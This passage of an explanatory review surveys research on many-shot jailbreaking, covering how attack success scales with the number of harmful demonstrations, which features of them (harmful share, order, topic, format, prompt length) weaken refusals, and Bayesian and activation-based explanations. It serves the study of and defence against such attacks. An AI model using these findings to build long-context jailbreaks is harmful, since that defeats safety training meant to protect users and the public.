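Anil and colleagues also measured in-context learning on six sets of ordinary questions on subjects such as logic, general knowledge and common sense. They used the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, so there was no safety training to overcome. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers again followed power laws as the number of demonstrations grew.

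They take this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer who weakened those mechanisms to stop the attack might also make the model worse at learning legitimate tasks from examples. But quite different processes can produce power laws, so a shared type of curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Testing the idea requires examining what happens inside the model.

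### Larger models and faster learning

Models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family also followed power laws, and the larger ones generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' higher $\alpha$. Even a modest difference in $\alpha$ could make a large model much easier to attack. In the invented example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.75 would reduce the number of demonstrations needed to reach a 37% probability from 64 to 16.

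An appendix to the same paper complicates this finding. For an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a single formula to both the number of demonstrations $n$ and the model's size $N$:

$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

Here model size affects only the second term, which replaces $K$. The exponent for demonstrations, $\alpha_n$, is the same for every model. This formula fitted a test of truthful answers and a set of mathematics problems well, so on those tasks larger models did better at every length but didn't learn faster from demonstrations. It didn't fit the psychopathy questions. So whether size changes the speed of learning seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the family of models.

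The comparison within the Claude 2.0 family is still worrying, because all its models had been through reinforcement learning and the larger ones were more vulnerable. But this doesn't mean that a large model from one developer will be easier to attack than a small model from another, since their safety training may differ far more than their size.

### Other formulas fit about as well

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the power law with three alternatives: the bounded power law, an S-shaped logistic curve, and a formula that treats the model as working out from the examples which task it faces. They tested seven Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning questions, personality questions and a set of harmful demonstrations based on HarmBench.

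The power law's typical error was 16.8% of the average probability, and the errors of the other three ranged from 16.0% to 16.4%. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered much more. The power law's error was 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for one of the small Gemma models. (These errors are in probabilities, whereas Anil and colleagues had fitted the curve to negative log-likelihoods.)

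The choice of formula matters more when forecasting the effect of a long prompt from a few short ones. Arora and colleagues tested this with small models they had trained on artificial data. They fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points on a curve and predicted the rest. The power law's error was 6.2%, compared with 4.9% for the task-inference formula and 11.4% for the bounded power law. The bounded version had fitted the complete curves slightly better than the simple one, so its extra parameter seems to have hurt the forecasts. They didn't repeat the test on the larger models, so it's uncertain how far ahead a developer could reliably predict an attack's effect on those.

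The pattern can also fail for very long prompts. Arora and colleagues found that many models performed worse near the end of their context windows, so they left out the last 10% of each window. A model that handles long text badly might become harder to attack as the prompt grows, because it stops learning from the examples.

### Success rates on models from 2024 and 2025

The clearest later replication is by Ackerman and Panickssery, though it isn't fully independent, because Panickssery also worked on the 2024 study. They found a power law in Llama 3.1 8B. They also generated replies to 100 target questions from each of four test sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each reply was appropriate. The table shows the share of inappropriate replies, as a range where the judges differed.

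| Test set | 0 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 48 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1–2% | 3% | 21–22% (at 28) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |

The judges agreed closely, and the zero-shot rates were low, so the demonstrations account for nearly all of the increase. Four demonstrations had little effect on the harmful requests, while 48 had a large effect, similar to the result for Claude 2.0.

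Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, provide figures for larger commercial models. Their main table gives these attack success rates for models without any added defence, using 32 demonstrations and a classifier called LlamaGuard-3 as the judge:

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 74.8% |
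| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% |

In a further experiment with 32 to 256 demonstrations, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 rose with the length of the attack, but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 demonstrations.

The paper's two sets of results disagree for the smaller models. In the main table, Qwen2.5 7B has a success rate of 39.5% on HarmBench with 32 demonstrations. In the experiment that varied the number of demonstrations, its rate was 22.0% with 32 and reached 39.5% only with 256. The 63.5% rate for Llama 3.1 8B appears at 32 demonstrations in the table and at 64 in the other experiment. The results differ perhaps because the table reports each model's highest rate at any number of demonstrations. If so, the rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro might also come from attacks with more than 32 demonstrations,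 and their rates at 32 could be lower.

There is no zero-shot rate either, so we can't tell how much of the 10% the demonstrations caused. The four figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are within half a percentage point of one another, despite coming from two models and two sets of requests. A few ambiguous requests or mistakes by the judge may therefore account for part of each figure. They can't account for all of it, because the rates fell to between 4% and 5% when Chen and colleagues added their defence to the prompt.

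Even with these problems, the commercial models look much more resistant than the small open ones, although the result on model size might suggest the opposite. Differences in safety training are the most likely reason. Developers had known about the attack since 2024 and may have trained their later models against it, but Chen and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

Adding demonstrations does not always raise the attack's success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate peaked at 64 demonstrations and was lower at 128 and 256. Later work such as *PANDAS* (2025) selected demonstrations to raise the success rate further, and also found that using more of them did not always increase it.

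A model with an attack success rate of about 10% at 256 demonstrations might still be vulnerable to a longer attack. At the prompt lengths in the 2024 study, a 1-million-token context window has room for several thousand demonstrations. If a model's $\alpha$ is small but above zero and its $K$ is low, the rate would keep rising slowly across that range. Chen and colleagues report success rates rather than log-probabilities for these models, so we can't tell from their results whether the rate is still rising slowly or has stopped rising.

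Resistance to many-shot jailbreaking is also weak evidence of resistance to other attacks that use a long context. In the same tests, a method that moves a conversation step by step towards a harmful request succeeded against GPT-4o 46% of the time on HarmBench and every time on AdvBench.

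## Which features of the demonstrations matter

A prompt full of harmful demonstrations contains dangerous requests, an assistant that always complies, a repeated layout and a lot of text. Any of these features might weaken refusals. Researchers can separate their effects by changing one feature while holding the others constant.

Dai and Patel made the most systematic attempt to find which features matter. They mixed harmful demonstrations with harmless ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request. In both kinds, the assistant does what the user asks.

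### Three hypotheses

Suppose a prompt contains $N_h$ harmful and $N_b$ harmless demonstrations, followed by a harmful request. Dai and Patel tested three ideas about how these numbers affect the probability that the model complies.

- Total count: the demonstrations teach a general rule that the assistant complies, so only $N_b + N_h$ matters.
- Harmful count: harmless demonstrations add no information, because the model answers ordinary requests anyway, so only $N_h$ matters.
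- Joint count: both numbers matter, and not necessarily equally. Harmless demonstrations might raise compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should stay the same if a tester replaces half of 64 harmful demonstrations with harmless ones. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, it should stay the same if the tester adds 32 harmless demonstrations to 32 harmful ones.

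The experiments used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma-4-31B from Google and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. The 1,404 test requests came from HarmBench and two other public collections, and the harmful demonstrations came from a separate collection. Each model received every test request with two random draws of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 replies per condition. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones first except in experiments on order.

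The results are compliance rates, based on a classifier that detects refusals. With no demonstrations, the rates were already 10.3% for GPT-OSS, 15.7% for OLMo, 22.4% for Gemma and 33.8% for Llama.

### Harmful content matters more than the total

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel held the total number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100%. Compliance generally rose with the harmful share in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. They rejected the hypothesis for these three models at every total, using a chi-squared test, which checks whether rates differ by more than chance would explain.

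The harmless demonstrations in this test were general chat requests, which differ from harmful ones in topic and style as well as in harmfulness. So the researchers repeated the test with two other sets of harmless demonstrations. One contained requests that resemble unsafe ones. For the other, a language model rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with a similar sentence structure, so that a question about building a bomb became one about building a PC. The trends were the same, which is good evidence that the request's harmfulness matters, rather than its wording or subject.

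The result for GPT-OSS is less clear. Its compliance rate stayed low throughout, and the differences were significant at most totals with the chat requests but at none with the rewritten ones. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless demonstrations, but the closest comparison doesn't support this for GPT-OSS.

### Harmless examples can strengthen refusals

To test the harmful-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of compliance:

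$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of the harmless demonstrations. It should be zero if they don't matter, positive if they amplify the attack and negative if they dilute it. If the logarithms are natural, adding $N_b$ harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by $(N_b + 1)^{\beta_2}$. The last column of the table gives this factor for 31 harmless demonstrations.

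| Model | $\beta_2$ | Result | Change in odds with 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Dilution | −46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Dilution | −50% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant effect | −4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Slight amplification | +12% |

Halving the odds would reduce a compliance rate of 50% to 33%. The increase for GPT-OSS is much smaller, because a 12% rise in the odds would raise a rate of 10% to only about 11%. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained this model to resist long runs of harmful demonstrations but not mixtures.

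The dilution in Llama is large enough to reverse the attack. With 64 demonstrations, 16 of them harmful, its compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. An attacker who padded a prompt with ordinary conversation to make it look innocent would have made Llama safer, while the same padding would have barely weakened the attack on OLMo.

The researchers attribute dilution to the way ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the role of a "helpful and harmless" assistant. Their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because every added demonstration also lengthened the prompt. A comparison with the same amount of filler text would show how much of the decline comes from the helpful content.

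### The harmful share in newer models

The multimodal study by Zhang and colleagues included a similar test on more recent models, with eight demonstrations in every prompt. These are the attack success rates for text attacks:

| Harmful share | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| 75% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% |
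| 100% | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |

The rate rises with the harmful share in all seven models tested, so the total-count hypothesis fails here too. Most of the increase comes before the last step, from six harmful demonstrations to eight, which added less than one point on GPT-5.4.

The same study allows a rough test of whether harmless demonstrations dilute the effect of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested four harmful demonstrations alone and, separately, four harmful demonstrations mixed with four harmless ones. In all seven models, the success rate was lower with the mixed set, by 7.5 points on Gemini, 5 on Qwen3-VL-8B and only 0.6 on GPT-5.4. Several of these differences are close to the variation between runs, but all seven would rarely go in the same direction by chance.

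This agrees with the dilution in Llama and Gemma, though the two studies measure slightly different things. Zhang and colleagues include refusals among the benign examples, and a refusal opposes the attack more directly than ordinary help does. Their harmful demonstrations also contained the optimised alterations described earlier.

### Training stages

The Allen Institute publishes versions of OLMo from different points in its training, so Dai and Patel could look for the stage at which harmless demonstrations stopped mattering. The first version had only supervised fine-tuning. The next also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The final version added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

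After supervised fine-tuning alone, harmless demonstrations increased compliance with harmful requests. The coefficient $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 such demonstrations would raise the odds of compliance by about 38%. After DPO, the coefficient was −0.011, which is not significantly different from zero. The last training stage barely changed it, although that stage lowered the overall compliance rate.

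Examples of ordinary helpfulness seem to have made this model more cooperative in general, including with harmful requests, until DPO broke that connection. But the evidence comes from one model family and one training run. Each stage also uses different data as well as a different method, so the cause could be something in the DPO data rather than the use of preference pairs. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage in their abstract, but later say only that it "coincides with" the change.

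The result also can't explain why the finished models differ. Llama and Gemma show clear dilution, while the finished OLMo shows almost none, but the developers of Llama and Gemma have not released comparable intermediate versions to test.

### Order

The position of harmful demonstrations in the prompt can matter as much as their number. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways: with the harmful ones first, last, in the middle, alternating with the harmless ones, and in random order.

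Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most often when the harmful demonstrations came last, just before the request. Alternating and random orders produced the next highest rates. Compliance was lowest when the harmful demonstrations came at the beginning or in the middle, with nearly the same rate for both, so their exact position seems to matter little once harmless examples separate them from the request. Moving the harmful block from the beginning to the end raised compliance by 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS, order changed compliance by at most 2 points.

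Putting the harmful demonstrations last has the strongest effect when they are scarce. When 16 of the 64 demonstrations were harmful, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time if they came last and 22% to 32% of the time in the other arrangements, compared with 22% with no demonstrations. When 48 were harmful, the alternating order produced slightly more compliance than putting them last (72.5% against 68.3%), probably because most of the examples near the request were harmful in either case.

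In the regression experiments, the harmful demonstrations always came after the harmless ones, where the recency effect usually makes them most effective. The dilution in Llama and Gemma therefore didn't come from pushing the harmful examples away from the request. The dilution might be larger in a real conversation, where harmless exchanges could also come after the harmful ones.

The multi-turn experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't contradict the recency effect, although they concluded from it that accumulated evidence matters rather than its placement in time. The experiment changed how the prompt divides the demonstrations into messages. It didn't compare harmful examples near the request with harmful examples far from it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 47.1% with several turns and 53.1% with a single turn, a wider gap than on GPT-5.4, but success still rose with the number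 and share of harmful examples.

### Topic

An attacker who wants information on a subject may have no examples of harmful answers about it. Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations on other subjects would work instead. They took their final requests from the deception category and drew the demonstrations either from the discrimination category alone or from every category except deception.

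The discrimination examples failed to produce deceptive content, but a mix of examples from the three other categories worked about as well as demonstrations of deception itself. The researchers suggest that a long enough set of varied demonstrations could serve as a universal jailbreak, usable for any request.

Deception was a favourable case for the attack, though. In repeat tests with each of the four categories as the unseen one, the attack lost some of its effectiveness on most of them. It still improved steadily with more demonstrations, so an attacker without matching examples could compensate with a longer prompt.

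Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the demonstrations cover more categories of harm. They used eight harmful demonstrations each time, drawn from one, two, four or eight categories. For text attacks on GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 26.2% with one category to 31.3% with two, 35.7% with four and 41.9% with eight. On Gemini 3.5 it rose from 27.5% to 43.7%.

Variety might not be the only reason for this rise. If the demonstrations come from the same categories as the test requests, using more categories also makes it more likely that one demonstration matches the subject of the request. The 2024 experiment avoids this problem by leaving the target category out. The studies suggest that both matching and varied examples help an attack, but they don't show how much each contributes.

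### Format

A model might copy the layout of the demonstrations without copying their compliance. To test this, Dai and Patel began each demonstration answer with a fixed phrase, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help, and counted how often the model's reply began the same way.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals. The share of demonstrations that were harmful hardly affected this. When only a quarter were harmful, Llama complied less often than with no demonstrations, but at least 86% of its replies still began with the label. A model can evidently copy the layout of the demonstrations without copying their content.

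Gemma, by contrast, used the cheerful phrase in 52.1% of the replies that complied and 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has picked up from the prompt, including layout. That inference depends on the cheerful phrase, because Gemma rarely copied the neutral label in any reply. Gemma may have left the phrase out of refusals simply because an offer to help makes little sense at the start of one.

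The cheerful phrase also made some models more likely to comply and others less likely. It raised the compliance rate by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma, and had no effect on GPT-OSS.

Anil and colleagues had earlier measured how changing the format of the whole dialogue affects the power law. They took the demonstrations in which the assistant insults the user and swapped the user and assistant labels, replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer", or translated the conversation into another language.

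Each change in layout shifted the intercept but barely changed the slope, so additional demonstrations helped at about the same rate. If anything, the unusual layouts made the attack slightly stronger, possibly because they looked less like the conversations in the model's safety training. A filter that searches for repeated "user" and "assistant" labels would miss all of these versions except perhaps the swapped one.

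### Length

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption behind all these results, that the model responds to what the demonstrations contain. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, they conclude that context length is the main factor. They report that refusals failed even when they filled the prompt with one repeated example or with lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text.

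The experiments tested Llama and Qwen models with up to about 128,000 tokens of context. They used 50 harmful requests that the models had refused when nothing else was in the prompt. GPT-4o judged the replies.

With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, harmful demonstrations had little effect until the context was nearly full. For Llama 3.1 70B, the attack success rate rose from 4% with 256 demonstrations to 78% with 512. Over the same range, it rose from 10% to 92% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0% to 22% for Qwen2.5 14B. Three other models stayed below 5% throughout.

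To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of demonstrations, Kim and colleagues built sets of long, medium and short examples, so that 128, 512 or 2,048 of them, respectively, filled the context. In this and later experiments, they also put an instruction at the top of the prompt assigning the model a role with no restrictions. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the three full-context sets succeeded 88%, 85% and 80% of the time, so a sixteenfold increase in the number of demonstrations had little effect. Prompt length clearly mattered for this model, since 128 medium-length examples, which take up about 32,000 tokens, succeeded only 4% of the time.

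But the length of the prompt doesn't predict the result once its content changes. The table shows success rates with the same role-play instruction and a nearly full context, for four of the models:

| Content of the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and request only | 3% | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Harmful demonstrations | 85% | 0% | 87% | 4% |
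| Harmless demonstrations | 33% | 2% | 71% | 3% |
| One harmless example repeated | 85% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Essays | 15% | 0% | 68% | 9% |
| Lorem ipsum prose | 95% | 5% | 18% | 7% |

Filling the context had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 72B, whatever the text was. In the two models it did affect, prompts of equal length gave results ranging from 15% to 95% and from 8% to 87%. The kind of text clearly matters as well, but its effect varies by model, since the essays worked on the affected Qwen model and the lorem ipsum on the affected Llama model.

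Some of the largest changes happened in very short prompts. Adding one harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens, raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%, but with 256 harmless pairs it fell to 0%. Length can't explain such a large jump after one pair. It seems more likely that the role-play instruction works or fails depending on what comes between it and the request.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Kim and colleagues tested harmless, repeated and meaningless text only in combination with that instruction. Their results show that such text can help an existing jailbreak succeed, but not that thousands of words of lorem ipsum would make a model answer a plain harmful request.

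### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is sharpest over harmless demonstrations. Kim and colleagues found that on Llama models, these often worked better than harmful ones, and inferred that models acquire a general tendency to respond whatever the content. This is close to the total-count hypothesis, which Dai and Patel rejected for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that both studies tested. Several differences in design could explain the conflict:

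| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 1,404 | 50, all refused beforehand |
| Role-play jailbreak instruction | No | Yes, in most experiments |
| Longest prompts | 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters | About 128,000 tokens |
| Choice of words in replies | Some randomness | Always the most probable |
| What counts as success | Any reply that isn't a refusal | A reply that GPT-4o judges unsafe |

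The success rates in Kim and colleagues jump between almost 0% and almost 100%, and the way the models chose their words may help to explain why. If a model always picks the most probable next word, a harmful answer with a probability of 40% never appears as long as a refusal is more likely. A small change in the prompt can then move many requests from refusal to compliance at once.

It may also explain an odd result for Llama 3.1 8B. With the ordinary instruction, harmful demonstrations never succeeded against it, whether there was one or 512, although Ackerman and Panickssery had succeeded on the same model with much shorter attacks. As Kim and colleagues added demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers fell steadily. This means the answers were becoming more likely, but apparently not likely enough to replace the refusals.

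Testing only 50 requests adds uncertainty too. Each request accounts for 2 percentage points, and repeating the experiment with the demonstrations in a different order doesn't show whether other requests would give the same result. The differences between 15% and 95% are far too large to be explained by the choice of requests, but the smaller rises and falls could easily depend on it.

Findings on topic also conflict. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied demonstrations over ones on a single topic. They suggest that their examples, which came largely from public collections, may have been less novel to the models than the freshly generated ones in the 2024 study. They also didn't test whether demonstrations on one topic work for a topic missing from the prompt, where variety had made the clearest difference.

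The two main findings can both be true if they apply to different conditions. Dai and Patel's prompts contained at most 256,000 characters of demonstrations, or roughly 64,000 tokens. Up to that length, and with no other jailbreak in the prompt, changing the content of the demonstrations but not their number had a large effect on three of the four models. The sudden rises that Kim and colleagues found with an ordinary instruction came in longer prompts, which almost filled the models' context windows.

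A model might behave unreliably near 128,000 tokens because it handles text near the limit of its context window poorly, rather than because the prompt is too long in itself. This is consistent with a result for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has a far larger window. At the same prompt length, repeating a harmless example reduced the attack's success rate from 13% to 3%. However, Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise in the success rate near its limit either, so a nearly full window isn't enough to cause one.

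The stronger claim, that the content of the demonstrations hardly matters, doesn't fit the evidence from either study. To measure the effect of length alone, a researcher would have to fill the context window with harmless or meaningless text, leave out the role-play instruction and make a plain harmful request.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests from AdvBench in contexts of different lengths. The models generally refused requests that were stated openly. They refused less often when they had to piece the request together from fragments, especially in longer contexts. They could often reconstruct the request correctly and still answered it. Long contexts therefore seem to be a greater problem when the harmful purpose is implicit.

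## Why demonstrations weaken refusal

The effect of harmful demonstrations depends on their number, content and position in the prompt. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is that the demonstrations serve as evidence about what kind of text comes next. The second is that they act like a brief round of training on harmful answers. The third is that circuits inside the model copy the pattern of compliance. All three may be partly right, because the first mainly describes behaviour and the other two describe mechanisms that could produce it.

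### Demonstrations as evidence

Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe a model as a mixture of two modes. In the harmful mode it tends to comply with harmful requests, and in the safe mode it tends to refuse them. The probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = (1 - \lambda)\,S(y \mid x) + \lambda\,H(y \mid x)$$

where $H$ and $S$ are the answer's probabilities in the harmful and safe modes. The prior, $\lambda$, is the probability of the harmful mode before the model reads any demonstrations. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small, but both papers assume that it never reaches zero.

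Demonstrations change the balance between the modes. For demonstrations $d_1, \dots, d_k$, Bayes' theorem gives the new odds of the harmful mode:

$$\frac{P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)}{P(s \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \frac{P(d_1, \dots, d_k \mid h)}{P(d_1, \dots, d_k \mid s)}$$

If the demonstrations are independent of one another within each mode, the last fraction is a product with one factor per demonstration. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

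$$L_k = L_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i$$

Here $L_0 = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ is the log-odds of the harmful mode at the start, and $L_k$ is its log-odds after $k$ demonstrations. Each term $w_i = \log\frac{P(d_i \mid h)}{P(d_i \mid s)}$ is the evidence from one demonstration. A compliant answer to a harmful request is more likely in the harmful mode, so its term is positive. A refusal has a negative term. If every harmful demonstration supplies the same evidence $\alpha$, the formula becomes

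$$L_k = L_0 + k\alpha, \qquad P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L_k}}$$

The probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In a hypothetical case where the prior is 0.001 and each demonstration adds 0.7 units of evidence, each demonstration roughly doubles the odds, since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the harmful mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
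| 5 | −3.4 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 15 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 20 | 7.1 | 99.9% |

The first five demonstrations raise the probability by 3 points and the next five by 49, although each one supplies the same amount of evidence. GPT-4's success rates on AdvBench rose in a similar way, from 1% with five demonstrations to 46% with ten. They reached 79% with 15 and then levelled off, at 81% with 20.

Zhang and colleagues allow for this by separating the mode from the outcome. If an attack succeeds with probability $p_h$ in the harmful mode and $p_s$ in the safe mode, its overall success rate is

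$$p_s + (p_h - p_s)\,P(h \mid d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

With $p_s = 0$ and $p_h = 0.81$, the invented example gives success rates of 3%, 42%, 79% and 81%, very close to GPT-4's. But the match is weak evidence for the theory, because three adjustable numbers can easily fit a short series of measurements.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Wei and colleagues used the mixture to prove a theorem about the number of demonstrations an attack needs. It rests on three assumptions:

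- A request is equally likely in both modes, so only the answers carry evidence.
- Within a single mode, earlier demonstrations don't affect the answer to the current request.
- The modes are distinguishable. For some $\Delta > 0$, the harmful mode's most likely answer to a harmful request is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely in that mode as in the safe one, and the reverse holds for the safe mode's answer.

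The theorem rates the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the expected harmfulness comes within $\varepsilon$ of its level in the harmful mode if the number of harmful demonstrations satisfies

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $\Delta = 0.7$, $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 15 demonstrations are enough. Making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only about ten more demonstrations, because the prior appears inside a logarithm. If real models worked this way, safety training that only lowered the prior would give little protection against long prompts.

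A matching result covers demonstrations of refusal, with $1-\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. Wei and colleagues suggest that this explains why one or two refusals help as a defence, while an attack needs many more demonstrations. But in the same example the formula gives five refusals, even though the model's expected harmfulness is already within 0.001 of the safe level with none. The theorem also doesn't cover a prompt that already contains harmful demonstrations, whose evidence the refusals would have to outweigh.

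The assumption that earlier demonstrations have no effect within a mode is too strong for real models. In Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama copied the label "Answer:" from the demonstrations into most of its refusals, so the demonstrations affected even its refusals. The theorem describes an idealised model, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular number of demonstrations will work on a real one.

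Wolf, Wies and colleagues had already reached a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). As Anil and colleagues summarise it, if a language model performs Bayesian inference over its context, then a long enough prompt exists to elicit any behaviour the model is capable of. Making a behaviour rare would therefore not rule it out. But an attacker might be unable to find such a prompt, or it might not fit in the context window.

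### What safety training changes

In the Bayesian account, training could protect a model by lowering the prior or by reducing the evidence that each demonstration supplies. Arora and colleagues tried to tell these apart by fitting a formula to the way behaviour changes with the number of examples. For two competing tasks, their formula implies that the odds after $n$ examples are

$$\frac{\rho^{+}}{\rho^{-}} \left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

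Here $\rho^{+}$ and $\rho^{-}$ are the priors of the two tasks, and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities of an example under each. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how efficiently the model learns from each example, so the evidence per example is $\kappa \log(P^{+}/P^{-})$.

They first tested the method on small models they had trained on equal amounts of artificial text from five sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should have been, and longer examples led to faster learning. Supervised fine-tuning on one source then shifted the prior abruptly towards it, though larger models needed more training before the shift. Small amounts of fine-tuning left most of what the models had learned about the other sources intact. DPO changed more of it, and also lowered the fitted probabilities for the source it was meant to favour.

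Arora and colleagues then compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. The trained version had lower priors for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits. But with enough examples, the probability of the unwanted task approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that this training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to bring back with examples.

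This conclusion depends on the formula, because the prior is fitted rather than observed directly. Formulas without a prior fit the data about as well. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

The conclusion also doesn't seem to hold for every model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks with 256 demonstrations succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash only 10.7% of the time. A lower prior alone can't explain this resistance, because 256 demonstrations at 0.7 units each would supply 179 units of evidence, enough to overcome any plausible prior. Either each demonstration must count for far less in this model, or the model must usually refuse even in its "harmful" mode.

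Zhang and colleagues looked for the two modes more directly. They recorded internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and grouped the states into one, two, three or four clusters. Two clusters gave the best fit after a penalty for complexity. But the prompts also differed in their text, so the clusters might reflect different kinds of prompt. The result also doesn't show that one cluster causes refusals and the other causes compliance.

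### Demonstrations as temporary training

Although a prompt doesn't change a model's weights as training does, Chen and colleagues argue that harmful demonstrations have much the same effect as fine-tuning on harmful answers, but only while the model processes the prompt. They support this with a measurement and a mathematical argument.

Chen and colleagues studied a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They gave the model harmful and harmless prompts on their own and found the two directions along which the activations varied most. The two kinds of prompt fell in different regions of a plot with those directions as its axes. The researchers then placed a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations and added its activations to the same plot.

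In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the request was in the harmful region with one demonstration. It moved steadily towards the harmless region as more were added, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side.

The drift is evidence that demonstrations change how these models represent the request itself. But the paper reports no control with the same number of harmless demonstrations, so some of the drift could come from the longer prompt or the question-and-answer format. The map also shows only two dimensions of a much larger space.

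Crossing the boundary doesn't seem to be enough to produce a harmful answer either. In the same paper, attacks on Qwen2.5 7B with 32 demonstrations succeeded between 22% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment and the set of requests. If the request's position on the map determined the outcome, nearly all of these attacks should have succeeded, because the request had already crossed the boundary with 16 demonstrations. The drift may only make refusal less likely, or it may be a side effect of some other change.

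The mathematical argument begins with a way of rewriting one step of the model's calculation. Let $W$ be a matrix of weights that a layer applies to an input $a$. If the demonstrations change the input to $a + \delta$, then

$$W(a + \delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}\right) a$$

The layer produces the same output as it would with the original input and slightly different weights. In this sense, the demonstrations act like a temporary change to the weights. But the identity holds for any change in the input, including harmful demonstrations or a recipe, so it doesn't show that the new weights resemble those that harmful training would produce.

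Chen and colleagues then write the request's activation as if the model had taken one training step on the $N$ demonstrations. For small steps, the change in the activation is approximately

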